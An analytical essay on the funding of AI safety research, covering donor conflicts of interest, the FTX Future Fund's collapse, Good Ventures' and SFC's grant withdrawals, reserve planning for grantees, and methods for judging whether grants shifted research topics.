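Disclosure is much easier. When a grant concerns a particular company, the grantmaker could publish the donor's name and roughly how much of the donor's wealth is in that company. SFF already names the donors behind each grant, so it would only need to add their relevant holdings. The public learns about Tallinn's and Schmidt's stakes mainly from the press. Good Ventures has to list its investments in an annual tax return, which comes out long after the year it covers.

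Disclosing a donor's shares lets readers examine the research more sceptically, but it does not change the donor's motives or replace money lost in a crash. It would also help grantees plan, because a group whose three main donors all hold Anthropic shares could see that it needs a fourth donor who holds none.

Recusal, meaning that a person with an interest stays out of a decision, works for staff and part-time evaluators. It is harder for a donor, because everyone knows whose money it is. Tallinn decides how much each SFF recommender directs, and in 2025 he could also adjust the final amounts. For grants to groups that test Anthropic, he could give up both powers by giving a fixed sum to recommenders he cannot replace for several years. A one-year term would protect them less, since recommenders hoping to be invited back may try to guess what he wants. Recusal does not affect the size of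 the budget after a crash.

Paying grants in advance helps with both problems. A group that holds three years' money can publish an awkward finding without fearing for next year's salaries, and a fall in AI shares does not affect the cash it already has. Suppose a donor promises $10 million a year for three years, but shares crash after the first payment and the donor cuts the other two to $6 million each. The group receives $22 million in total. If the donor had paid everything at the start, the group would have the full $30 million and two years to find other support or shrink gradually.

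The disadvantage is that the donor can no longer stop a project that goes badly. For this reason, Schmidt Sciences usually pays for large projects one year at a time, which leaves its grantees more exposed to a crash.

A donor who wants to keep that control can sell enough shares to cover each grant when they promise it, and hold the proceeds in cash or short-term government bonds. This protects the grantee from a crash, but not from a donor who changes their mind. Selling can be very costly during a boom. By Bass's figures, Good Ventures would have missed about $7.2 billion in gains if it had sold all its Anthropic shares for $500 million in early 2025. But at the later value Bass gives, selling only about a quarter of the shares would raise $2 billion, enough to cover two years of Coefficient's AI grants at the 2026 rate.

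## Reducing dependence on a few donors

A fall in share prices can end a grant, but a donor may also go bankrupt, stop funding a field or object to something a grantee has said. AI safety groups have faced all three since 2022.

### FTX's unpaid promises

In February 2022 the FTX Foundation, the charity linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, launched the Future Fund to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety and pandemic preparation. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and said it might give up to $1 billion.

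By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Its staff chose 25 of them, worth $73 million. An open call with more than 1,700 applications led to another 69, worth $26 million, and regrantors picked the other 168, worth $31 million. By September the total had reached about $160 million. That figure covers commitments to every cause, so it doesn't show how much went to AI safety or how much grantees had received.

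On 10 November the fund's whole team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees had already left a job or hired people because they had been promised money, which they now had little hope of receiving.

Groups that had already received their grants might have to return them. The managers of a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover payments it made before the collapse and share the money among its creditors. American law lets them seek some ordinary payments from the previous 90 days, and payments from the previous two years or more if the company was insolvent or committing fraud. A lawyer at Open Philanthropy warned that people who had received FTX money since about 11 August would probably have to return some or all of it, so a group could have money in the bank and still be afraid to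 use it for salaries.

Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism and several related projects, agreed in 2023 to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million. This was all the money it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, for AI safety and other causes. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, said it would return $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million between May and September 2022, and in 2023 the estate asked a court for records of how the center had used the money.

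Other funders replaced some of what grantees lost. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offered them quick decisions through its speculation grants, and Open Philanthropy invited them to apply. But Open Philanthropy also paused most new commitments in this area and then raised its standard for grants, because less money was suddenly available for the same projects.

The Future Fund gave more than 100 regrantors their own budgets, which let them back ideas that its staff would have passed over. This did not make grantees' funding more secure, because all the money came from one fortune. A group with grants from two regrantors and from the fund's staff could lose all three at once.

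### Good Ventures leaves some fields

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It also no longer planned to expand into new causes. The subjects it dropped included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, the possible consciousness of digital minds, and much of the work linked to the rationalist community, which grew up around the online forum LessWrong. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise.

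Moskovitz gave some of his reasons in public exchanges with critics. He wrote that money had come to feel almost unlimited, and that he and his colleagues had wrongly assumed the same of everything else a grant uses up, such as attention and reputation. He wanted AI safety to get more of those resources. He first tried to cut only the grants that caused trouble, but found he could not tell in advance which ones would. He also did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to let its staff choose.

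Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, said the policy looked more like a blacklist than a decision to focus on fewer subjects. Open Philanthropy could apparently no longer fund Lightcone, even though Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still supported. Habryka also feared the effect on other people's thinking, because he believed that anyone who follows arguments honestly will sometimes reach an unpopular conclusion, and researchers would learn that they could lose their funding for it.

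Open Philanthropy had been one of Lightcone's main funders. At the end of 2024, Lightcone publicly appealed for about $3 million to cover the next 12 months.

The field as a whole did not shrink. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed about twice as much to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 as in 2024. The cut was less than 5% for the donor but still large for the groups that lost funding, and groups working on the abandoned subjects had few other places to apply. Good Ventures was entitled to change its mind, and a donor worried about reputation may reasonably prefer a clear rule to many awkward decisions. But Open Philanthropy's staff could not protect grantees they still thought worth funding.

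By the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2026 Main Round, Moskovitz no longer excluded Lightcone and was willing to fund it on the advice of SFF's evaluators. SFF's grant list shows $3.01 million from him for Lightcone, 82% of the total recommended for it. The recommendation came more than two years after the withdrawal, longer than most small groups could wait.

### SFC refuses some of the grants its evaluators recommended

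Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs SFF's rounds and helps arrange the payments. In 2026, it declined to arrange payments for some grants that evaluators had recommended.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC considers itself responsible for the effects of the grants it helps to make, so it may refuse one if it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. SFC wanted advice on the most disputed cases from organisations working in the same field, so it invited a group of them to review 30 to 35 proposals and give a positive or negative opinion on each, or abstain. If these proposals all came from the Main Round, the panel considered about one in six of that round's roughly 200 proposals.

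SFC initially told speculators and recommenders that the panel voted on grants and could approve or veto them. It later said that this was wrong and that the panel had only ever been meant to advise. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake and attributed it to confusion inside SFC. A recommender who believed the panel had a veto could have spent less time on a proposal that seemed likely to be vetoed.

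The panel had nine members, and four agreed to let SFC name them: the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, the Foundation for American Innovation, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The first three were also applicants. For the same round, SFF lists $492,000 for the Center for AI Safety, $875,000 for FAR.AI and $1.04 million for the Foundation for American Innovation. Andrew Critch, who sits on SFC's board, has a part-time post at the Berkeley centre.

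None of this shows that a panel member treated a competitor unfairly, and people who know a field well usually have ties to it. But SFC shares each member's opinions only with its own staff and the funders. Speculators and recommenders see at most how many members were for and against. This secrecy probably makes members more candid, but it also means a rejected applicant cannot find out whether a rival objected.

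On 9 September Ashkie published an update on the round. Manifund quotes him as admitting that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC also said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend funding work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI.

The evaluators' account is less complete. *SFF is very suboptimal*, which a recommender wrote before the grants were settled, mentions "confusing policies" meant to avoid funding a large fraction of advocacy projects. It says the policies wasted evaluation time, left several groups of people unsure where they stood and risked losing good grants. A second recommender from the same round endorsed the whole criticism, but said SFF had asked them to delay writing about their biggest concern until it settled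 a final policy in September. That request may have been reasonable while SFC was still deciding, but it kept a criticism private during the months when it could have affected the decision.

Some evaluators lost faith in the system, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in SFF four times, still describes it in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* as complementary to its new rival.

SFC was right that a company which handles grants may refuse to handle a harmful one, but it decided what it would refuse too late, after applicants had written their proposals and recommenders had studied them. The rule about violence is fairly clear, but the rule about inflaming discussion leaves much more to SFC's judgement. SFC did not exclude every campaign for strict measures, since PauseAI Global and its German branch both remained on the final list, but a cautious applicant still has to guess how strongly it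 may criticise an AI company.

On 3 October, SFF withdrew its grant recommendation for John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, three days after publishing it. According to Manifund, SFF said it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", and that the donors would not pay the rest of the grant. Manifund does not say what the statements were, so its readers cannot judge whether SFF overreacted. Wentworth had already received a speculation grant. The round's published total fell by about $1.4 million between early and mid-October, but Manifund does not say how much of that was Wentworth's.

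The 2026 round had two donors and twelve recommenders with different views, yet SFC could hold up any of their choices. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* makes a related complaint that ordinary foundations often drift from their funders' aims. Lightcone promises in its launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, that donors keep full control of their money and that there are "no vetoes or constraints" on recommendations. Only one round has been decided, so that promise has not been tested much. A platform can also come under pressure from its payment partners, its lawyers or its largest donors.

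### The charge of a "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser who used Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research, accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of spending a few billionaires' money to manufacture public fear of AI.

Sacks was right that a few people supply much of the money. Coefficient alone distributed nearly three-quarters of what the main grantmakers gave in 2025. But this does not show that the money created public fear of AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and was 50% in 2025. Coefficient's spending grew fastest after concern had stopped rising. Earlier advocacy may still have influenced what people worried about, but people can also dislike AI because it threatens their jobs or fills the internet with fakes.

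The donors' opponents are also well funded. In August 2025, investors and executives from the AI industry launched Leading the Future, a political organisation opposed to strict state regulation, with more than $100 million. Their spending makes it hard to argue that one small group of donors controls the debate, though it does not excuse secrecy on the donors' side.

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Some of the fellows worked on AI policy for officials deciding how to regulate it, and critics feared that they would draw attention away from present harms, such as discrimination, and toward future catastrophes. Bordelon also described Open Philanthropy's personal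 and financial ties to AI companies that new rules could help or hurt.

Horizon has replied that it takes no policy positions and that its funders do not choose or place the fellows. Such programmes are also well established, as scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since 1973. These points are fair but do not fully answer the concern, because a donor can influence policy without giving instructions, by paying for people who already share the donor's priorities. Fellows who want another job in the field also have a reason not to upset its largest funder.

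A fellowship would be easier to defend if it had several unconnected funders, or if it published who pays for each fellow, which office the fellow joins and what subjects they handle there.

Funding for journalism raises similar questions. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had pledged to spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on AI coverage by newsrooms and independent reporters. SFF's 2026 list includes $807,000 for Tarbell from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Readers of a Tarbell-funded article about Anthropic would reasonably want to know about his donation and his investment, even if he had never contacted the reporter.

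### The democratic objection

Some people, including the political theorist Rob Reich, object to private agenda-setting even when the donors are honest and open about it. In *Just Giving* (2018), Reich argues that a large gift for a public purpose is an exercise of power for which the donor answers to almost nobody. Unlike a politician or a company, a foundation has no voters who can remove it or customers who can leave, and its grantees are usually too dependent on it to complain.

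The public also pays for part of a tax-deductible gift. If a donor deducts $1 million at a tax rate of 35%, the government loses $350,000 that elected officials could have spent. Richer people usually pay higher rates, so the government gives the largest subsidy per dollar to the donors who already have the most influence.

Reich's argument applies to AI safety most strongly when donors pay for policy work, because a draft law, unlike a proof about learning algorithms, would affect everyone if passed. But pure research also helps set the agenda, since officials tend to draw on whatever expertise exists. If donors fund 50 experts on AI that escapes human control and two on AI in welfare offices, a government that asks for advice will probably hear much more about loss of control.

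Reich gives two reasons for a democracy to tolerate foundations. They can support minority views that an elected government would neglect, and they can take on slow or risky experiments that neither voters nor markets would pay for. If an experiment succeeds, a government can take it over.

The early history of AI safety fits the second reason well. In 2015 few governments would have paid academics to study how to control machines that did not exist yet. Private donors did, and some governments now have their own AI safety institutes. The reason is less persuasive for permanent work. If testing new AI models is a lasting public need, donors should help move it onto a public budget or into law, unless they think a government could not do the testing independently.

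The first reason depends on donors having different views, which they do to some extent. Schmidt Sciences has funded critics of the field, and SFF has funded protesters whom many technical researchers consider unhelpful. An elected government would probably not have funded all of them.

Disagreement among donors helps an unpopular researcher only if a donor who agrees with the researcher has enough money. The people who lost Good Ventures' support in 2024 could not replace it by finding a sympathetic donor with a hundredth of the budget. Private donors have therefore been much better at starting unusual AI safety work than at guaranteeing that it continues.

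### When a donor who pays 70% leaves

A research organisation that spends $10 million a year might receive $7 million from one donor and $3 million from several others. If the main donor leaves and the others stay, the organisation will run a deficit of $7 million a year unless it changes something.

Six months of reserves means $5 million in the bank, and eighteen months means $15 million. Because the smaller donors keep paying, both last longer than their names suggest. Dividing the reserves by the annual loss gives 5/7 of a year, or 8.6 months, in the first case and 15/7 years, or 25.7 months, in the second. The table also gives three other possibilities:

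| After the main donor's decision | With $5m | With $15m |
|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 8.6 months | 25.7 months |
| After three months, spending falls to $6m a year, with $0.5m for redundancy pay | 14 months | 54 months |
| No cuts, but the donor pays for one more year | 20.6 months | 37.7 months |
| No cuts, and the donor's bankruptcy forces the group to repay the last $7m | Insolvent at once | 13.7 months |

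Fundraising can take longer than 8.6 months. If the donor left just after SFF's annual deadline, the organisation would wait a year for the next one and about five more months for an answer. With $5 million in reserve, it would run out of money before then, even if it cut its spending to $6 million a year. With $15 million, it could wait without laying anyone off.

A faster grantmaker might help sooner, but very few grantmakers can give $7 million a year to one group. The largest recommendation in SFF's 2026 round was $3.68 million, so the organisation would need nearly two grants of that size every year. If Coefficient was the donor that left, the organisation would probably have to shrink however well it raised money. Eighteen months of reserves would let it finish its main projects and give staff time to find other jobs.

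Increasing a reserve from six months of spending to eighteen takes another $10 million, which would pay for about 240 projects of the size Manifund usually funds. If every group did the same, the field would have to set aside about a year's spending. Donors should therefore give priority to organisations that would be hard to rebuild, or whose work may anger a funder. For example, an evaluator that criticises powerful companies needs a large reserve more than a training course does, because the course can skip a year.

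Grantmakers can also discourage saving without meaning to. *SFF is very suboptimal* calls for paying more attention to runway. This would direct money to the groups that need it soonest, but an organisation that saves would then get less in the next round than one that spends everything. A donor who wants a grantee to be independent can avoid this by making a separate grant for reserves and promising not to count it against later applications.

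A promise of one final year's payment is cheaper, because it costs the donor nothing unless the donor leaves. In the example, it gives the organisation with $5 million almost as much time as an extra $10 million in the bank would. Good Ventures could have kept such a promise in 2024, but FTX could not have kept it in 2022. Only money the organisation already held would have helped then, preferably from a donor other than FTX.

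### More funders, longer grants and published reasons

A group with several funders will lose a donor more often than a group with one, but it will usually survive the loss. Suppose that five donors each provide a fifth of a group's budget, and that each has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will leave is 41%, compared with 10% for a single donor. But the chance that three or more will leave in the same year, taking most of the budget with them, is less than 1%.

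Having several donors protects an organisation less if they tend to leave together. They may own shares in the same AI companies, react to the same scandal or rely on one another's advice. An organisation should list the people behind its grants and consider what could make each of them stop giving.

More funders also mean more applications and reports, and each funder may want a slightly different project. SFF's matching pledges reward groups for finding new donors, but a group with four staff may do better with two reliable funders than with ten small ones. A large donor can reduce this work by accepting a report the group has already written for someone else.

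Multi-year grants protect a group from a donor's change of mind if the donor cannot easily cancel them. They are most useful when they end at different times. If three equal funders each make a three-year grant and one grant ends each year, the group never has to renew more than a third of its income at once. If all three end in the same month, the group may face a funding crisis every three years.

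None of these measures helps an applicant who cannot find out why a funder rejected them. If the refusal is vague, other donors may suspect a serious problem and stay away. A clear reason lets other donors decide whether they share the objection. For example, a donor who learns that SFC rejected a project for being too confrontational may be happy to fund it.

In January 2023, the Future of Life Institute explained in unusual detail why it had rejected a $100,000 grant to a foundation linked to *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right Swedish newspaper, after sending a letter of intent. The institute wrote that it had not known how extreme the newspaper was when it first considered the proposal. It had also been wary of harsh labels because people use them so casually, but its own checks confirmed that such labels can be accurate. The explanation let outsiders see where the institute's first checks had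 failed, but the institute published it only after journalists had reported on the letter.

Publishing every refusal would be unfair to applicants. A public statement that someone's work is weak or dangerous can hurt their reputation for years, and a funder may be relying on a confidential tip that it cannot prove. SFC could instead publish its rules before applications open, and afterwards report how many recommended grants it refused under each rule. It could also send each refused applicant the full reason, which the applicant could share with other donors. If SFF withdraws a grant it has already announced, it should identify the statement or event that caused the decision and let the recipient publish a reply beside it.

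## Checking what the grants changed

A donor can choose grantees carefully and protect them from sudden losses but still change very little, because the researchers might have studied the same subject anyway or another donor might have paid. Donors therefore need to know whether their money moved research toward their topics and whether that research was good. A call for work on AI deception, for example, could attract many new researchers to the topic but produce only poor tests.

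### The price of a change of subject

The best evidence on moving scientists to new topics comes from American health research. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded to targeted calls from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Scientists usually propose their own projects to the NIH. In a targeted call, the NIH sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. NIH staff told Myers they use these calls to fill gaps, so the topics are often ones scientists had neglected.

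Myers used software that compares the terms in two texts, giving rare terms more weight, to measure how similar each funding call was to a scientist's earlier papers. He then examined who applied, how much money each call offered and how many competitors the applicants could expect. The extra money needed to attract scientists to a call far from their earlier work indicates how hard they find it to switch.

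His main estimate is that shifting a scientist's research topic by one standard deviation takes about four times as much funding. An early version of the abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small step. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine and next testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

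Larger changes in research direction cost more. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimated that a scientist would want to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, which is more than any common NIH grant provides. Familiarity with the topic also influenced who applied much more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call's topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

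Myers also compared NIH applicants whose proposals were equally good but had different chances of funding. Chances can differ because the NIH scores a proposal against others in the same scientific field but pays for it from the budget of one disease institute, and some institutes have less money that year. Myers found that winning a targeted grant led scientists to publish more work, and work closer to the call's topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

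In the published paper, Myers found that targeted calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for these costs.

### How far AI safety resembles medical research

AI researchers can probably change subjects more easily than virologists can. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment routinely costs more than $100,000. A computer scientist who moves from image recognition to testing chatbots for deception can keep the same computers and some of the same code. AI safety is also a young field, so newcomers have less to catch up on.

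Other obstacles to switching topics are similar in both fields, since scientists build reputations in one subject and supervise students whose theses depend on it. AI researchers can also earn far more at a frontier company than on a charitable grant, so a donor may have to offer more to interest them. Nobody has repeated Myers's estimate for AI, and his dollar figures are not a sound basis for setting the size of a safety grant.

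His finding about who applies is more likely to hold for AI safety. A call for research on deceptive AI will mostly attract people who already work on something close to it. The donor gets more work from those people, which may be worth paying for, but brings few outsiders into the field. The economists in the British Alignment Project are an exception. If they are still studying AI five years after their grants end, the programme will have had a more lasting effect than the NIH calls did.

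### Grants and papers by topic

*A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset covering 2005 to June 2026, compares about $764 million in individual grants with the number of papers on each topic. Grants and papers often grew at different times. Papers on interpretability rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, although the dataset has only $1.04 million in grants for the topic. Grants for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, faster than publications did. But policy researchers often write reports and briefings, which a count of scientific papers excludes.

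The dataset's grant records have large gaps. They list $96.7 million for evaluations, which test what models can do, with only $1.5 million of that from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). But Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* confirms that Open Philanthropy recorded $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024 and gave 68% of it, about $19 million, to evaluations and benchmarking. Many grants in the dataset also have no specific topic. The true figure for interpretability is therefore probably well above $1.04 million.

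These gaps also weaken the dataset's most surprising finding, that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The government entries total about $339 million, but Coefficient says it committed $519 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and 2025 alone, much of which the dataset omits.

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A project that BlueDot Impact helped fund used a language model to classify every paper by its title and abstract, and counted 2,328 as AI safety papers. The yearly number rose from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025, or from 0.3% of accepted papers to 6.1%.

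The same project searched the roughly 2,300 papers available in full text and found ties to safety organisations or donors in about 600. Researchers thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a tie. By 2026, only 150 of 954 (16%) did.

Most of the growth therefore came from people with no visible tie to these donors or organisations. The search probably missed some ties because it covered only a fixed list of organisations and part of each paper. It also could not detect indirect influence, such as when a researcher without a grant takes up the subject because of a funded paper.

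### Leading a topic or following it

If a donor's grants and the number of papers on a topic rise together, the grants may have caused the increase in papers. Alternatively, the donor may have noticed a promising topic and started funding it, or the donor and the researchers may both have responded to something else, such as the release of ChatGPT.

Open Philanthropy seems mostly to have followed the field in funding interpretability. Its *TAIS RFP research areas* (2025) includes activation monitoring, toy models and interpretability benchmarks. But interpretability had been the largest safety topic at the three conferences since 2023, so the 2025 call cannot have made it the largest. The call may still have changed which interpretability questions people studied.

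A stronger case for donors leading is AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted. Redwood Research received about $25 million from Open Philanthropy between 2021 and 2023, plus $6.6 million from FTX's Future Fund, and had set out a research agenda on control by 2023. However, Redwood's first projects were on other topics, so the donors funded a team that only later found this one. That is a good argument for general support, but it does not show that donors can choose a topic in advance and make it grow.

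Companies can also make a topic grow. Papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, as companies adopted these methods to train their chatbots. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that companies' safety frameworks determine which evaluations people build, and that those evaluations shape which research can get funded and published. A donor who pays for evaluations may be following priorities that the companies set.

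The wider influence of company money is easier to document. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) links about 49,800 AI papers to their funders. Papers funded by the largest technology companies make up a shrinking share of papers at the top conferences, yet other researchers increasingly cite them. Company-funded papers also cite relatively little work from outside industry. These findings cover AI in general, and citations may reflect a company's fame or computing power as much as the quality of its research.

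The timing of Open Philanthropy's grants is another reason for caution. Its technical safety grants peaked at $81.7 million in 2021 and fell to about $28 million in 2024, by the count in *A genealogy of AI safety*. Over the same period, the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 31 to 370. Some of the earlier grants surely contributed to later papers, since research takes time. But the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave many more scientists a reason to study how chatbots go wrong.

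### How donors helped build a community

Donors can also influence research topics by funding the places where people learn which problems matter. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI safety grew into a community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. It covers online forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

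Ahmed and colleagues argue that the AI safety community's activities reinforce one another. A student might join a reading group, find a forum, get careers advice and take a job at an AI company, while still reading the forum's papers on making models safer. Members carry the community's ideas into the companies, universities and policy organisations they join. Ahmed and colleagues also describe how grants from the Future Fund strengthened and expanded the community in 2022.

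A modest amount of money could have a large effect partly by funding careers advice. Such a grant produces no papers directly, but it can influence what dozens of people work on for years. They might never thank the donor in a paper, so a search of acknowledgements would miss this influence.

According to a summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues also found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its close networks could lead to everyone thinking alike. A donor could make a topic popular but end up with many researchers who share the same mistaken assumption.

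Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe the community, so they had no comparison group. Their work shows how donors' money could have spread ideas, but not how many people would have reached the same ideas without that money.

### Comparing winners with near misses

A donor can check whether grants made a difference by following applicants who narrowly missed getting one. Comparing all winners with all rejected applicants would be misleading because the winners were probably better to begin with. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that reviewers' scores predicted later success even among funded projects. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations.

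Suppose a donor opens a call for proposals on deceptive AI. Before the call, the scientists who end up just above the funding cut-off and those just below it (the near misses) both write 20% of their papers on that subject. Three years later, the figure is 50% for the winners and 40% for the near misses. The grant probably explains only 10 percentage points of the winners' 30-point rise, because the near misses rose by 20 points without it. A donor who looked only at the winners would miss this.

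To compare grant winners with applicants who narrowly missed, the donor has to save every applicant's score and earlier papers before making the awards. A few years later, the donor should ask both groups what they worked on and who paid for it. If many near misses found money elsewhere, the comparison shows the effect of this donor's grant, which may be much smaller than the effect of having any grant at all. Reviewers who judge the papers should not know which applicants won.

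Some funders already have groups they could compare. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 applicants and funded 60, which leaves 41 for comparison. With groups of that size, the estimated difference in the share of people still working on alignment would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the comparison could detect only a large effect. Several funders could pool their results to narrow the margin.

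A lottery would be even better for proposals that reviewers cannot rank. If 20 applicants seem equally good and the donor can afford to fund 10, drawing lots is fair and makes the funded and unfunded groups comparable on average.

Neither method suits Coefficient's largest grants, because Coefficient often looks for one founder instead of ranking many applicants. Before each decision, its staff could write down how likely they think the project is to go ahead without Coefficient's money. They could then check how many rejected projects went ahead anyway, and whether their estimates were right.

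### Long, flexible grants and short, closely reviewed ones

The quality of funded research depends partly on the terms of the grant. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, with similar scientists who relied mainly on NIH grants. HHMI gave its scientists five-year terms and let them change projects. It was lenient at the first review, and anyone it dropped got two more years of declining support. NIH grants were shorter and paid for specific aims, and the money stopped if a renewal failed.

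The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s and about 400 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier records most resembled those of the HHMI group, and compared how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that HHMI support increased a scientist's publications by 39% and the number of their papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%.

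HHMI's scientists also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than their least-cited earlier paper. Donors should expect this if freedom encourages people to take risks, and a donor who punished every failure would probably lose the successes too.

The results may exaggerate the benefit of freedom. HHMI picks a very small elite and may see promise that does not show in a publication record. It also gives its scientists prestige and generous funding, which could help them whatever the terms of the grant. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH* calls the effect perhaps too good to be true and expresses doubt that the model would work for many more scientists.

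Myers and Tham (2023) give another reason for doubt. They asked American academics how they would respond to hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths. Size and length had little effect on how the researchers said they would work, but more effect on which researchers would want the grant. The researchers cared far more about extra money than extra time. These survey answers do not refute the result from Azoulay and colleagues, who observed real careers, since people may not predict their own behaviour well. But they suggest that a donor who offers long grants may benefit mainly by attracting different applicants.

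For AI safety, the case for flexible funding is stronger than the case for a fixed five-year plan. AI models change so quickly that a researcher held to a three-year-old proposal could be testing systems nobody uses. General support lets a group drop such a project, as Redwood's move to AI control shows. General support is riskier with an untested team, so a donor might begin with a one-year grant and offer longer support once the team has shown good judgement.

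### Few funders have published reviews of their results

Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Schmidt Sciences publish lists of grants, reasons for making them and examples of success. None has published a review that follows all its AI safety grants from a given year and reports how many achieved their aims, so a donor cannot work out a success rate from what they publish.

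In the 2025 annual letter, Coefficient Giving's chief executive reflected personally on what the organisation had learned from ten years of grantmaking, including how the value of early bets can compound, but did not evaluate its safety grants as a group. Coefficient has been more open about its forecasts. In 2022 it published the results of 743 predictions that staff made when recommending grants across all its causes. The predictions were fairly well calibrated. Events that staff thought 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. This is evidence of careful thinking, but a grantmaker can correctly predict that a group will hire five people and still be wrong about whether their research matters.

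SFF's evaluators judge plans, and SFF has not published a systematic comparison of their judgements with what grantees later achieved, so its selection method is largely untested. Schmidt Sciences lists papers from its grantees, but its newest calls for proposals are too recent to judge.

The Long-Term Future Fund used to explain its grants in detail, but Manifund noted that by summer 2026 it had not posted a payout report in a long time. In 2021 Nuño Sempere, an outside researcher, used public information to review grants the fund had made in 2018 and 2019. He judged that about half had done at least as well as expected, and found too little information to judge about a quarter. The review was rough, since he spent at most a couple of hours on each grant, but larger funders have not published even that much.

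A proper review need not cost much. A funder could choose 30 grants at random from those made three years earlier and pay two outside specialists to each spend a day on every grant. At $1,000 a day per specialist, this would cost $60,000. The specialists should see the original reasons for each grant and say whether the work changed anyone's later research, a company's practice or a law. Random selection is essential because funders and grantees remember their successes more easily than their failures.

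Prizes would make payment depend on this kind of review. *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) proposes paying for the most valuable safety research after it is finished, so that donors pay only for work that succeeded. Judges would know much more about finished work than about a proposal. But most researchers need a salary while they work, so prizes suit people who already have one. Judges could also reward work that looks impressive now and turns out to be wrong.

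### Who gets the credit

When several donors support the same project, each may claim the whole result. FAR.AI named five principal supporters when it announced more than $30 million in commitments. If each claimed all the research that money paid for, their reports would total more than $150 million of research.

A fairer measure is counterfactual credit, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the donor. It has to allow for displacement, which occurs when one donor's gift causes another donor to give less to the same recipient. Suppose a research group receives $1 million from two donors, A and B:

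| | With A's gift | Without A's gift |
|---|---|---|
| A gives the group | $400,000 | $0 |
| B gives the group | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| The group's total | $1,000,000 | $900,000 |
| B has left for other projects | $300,000 | $0 |

Funder A gave the group $400,000 but raised its income by only $100,000, because funder B gave $300,000 less than it otherwise would have.

If the group produces one useful result for every $100,000, it produces ten in all. A's gift caused only one of them, though A might claim all ten, or four in proportion to its gift. A should also get some credit for what B did with the $300,000. If B's other projects produce half as much per dollar, they add 1.5 results, so A's gift caused 2.5 in total. If B left the money in the bank, A's gift caused only one.

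Counterfactual credit can also add up to more than the total achieved. If the group could not have opened without both gifts, each donor could correctly claim to have caused all ten results. Their claims would add up to twenty, so the sum of donors' counterfactual claims is not a sound measure of what the whole field achieved.

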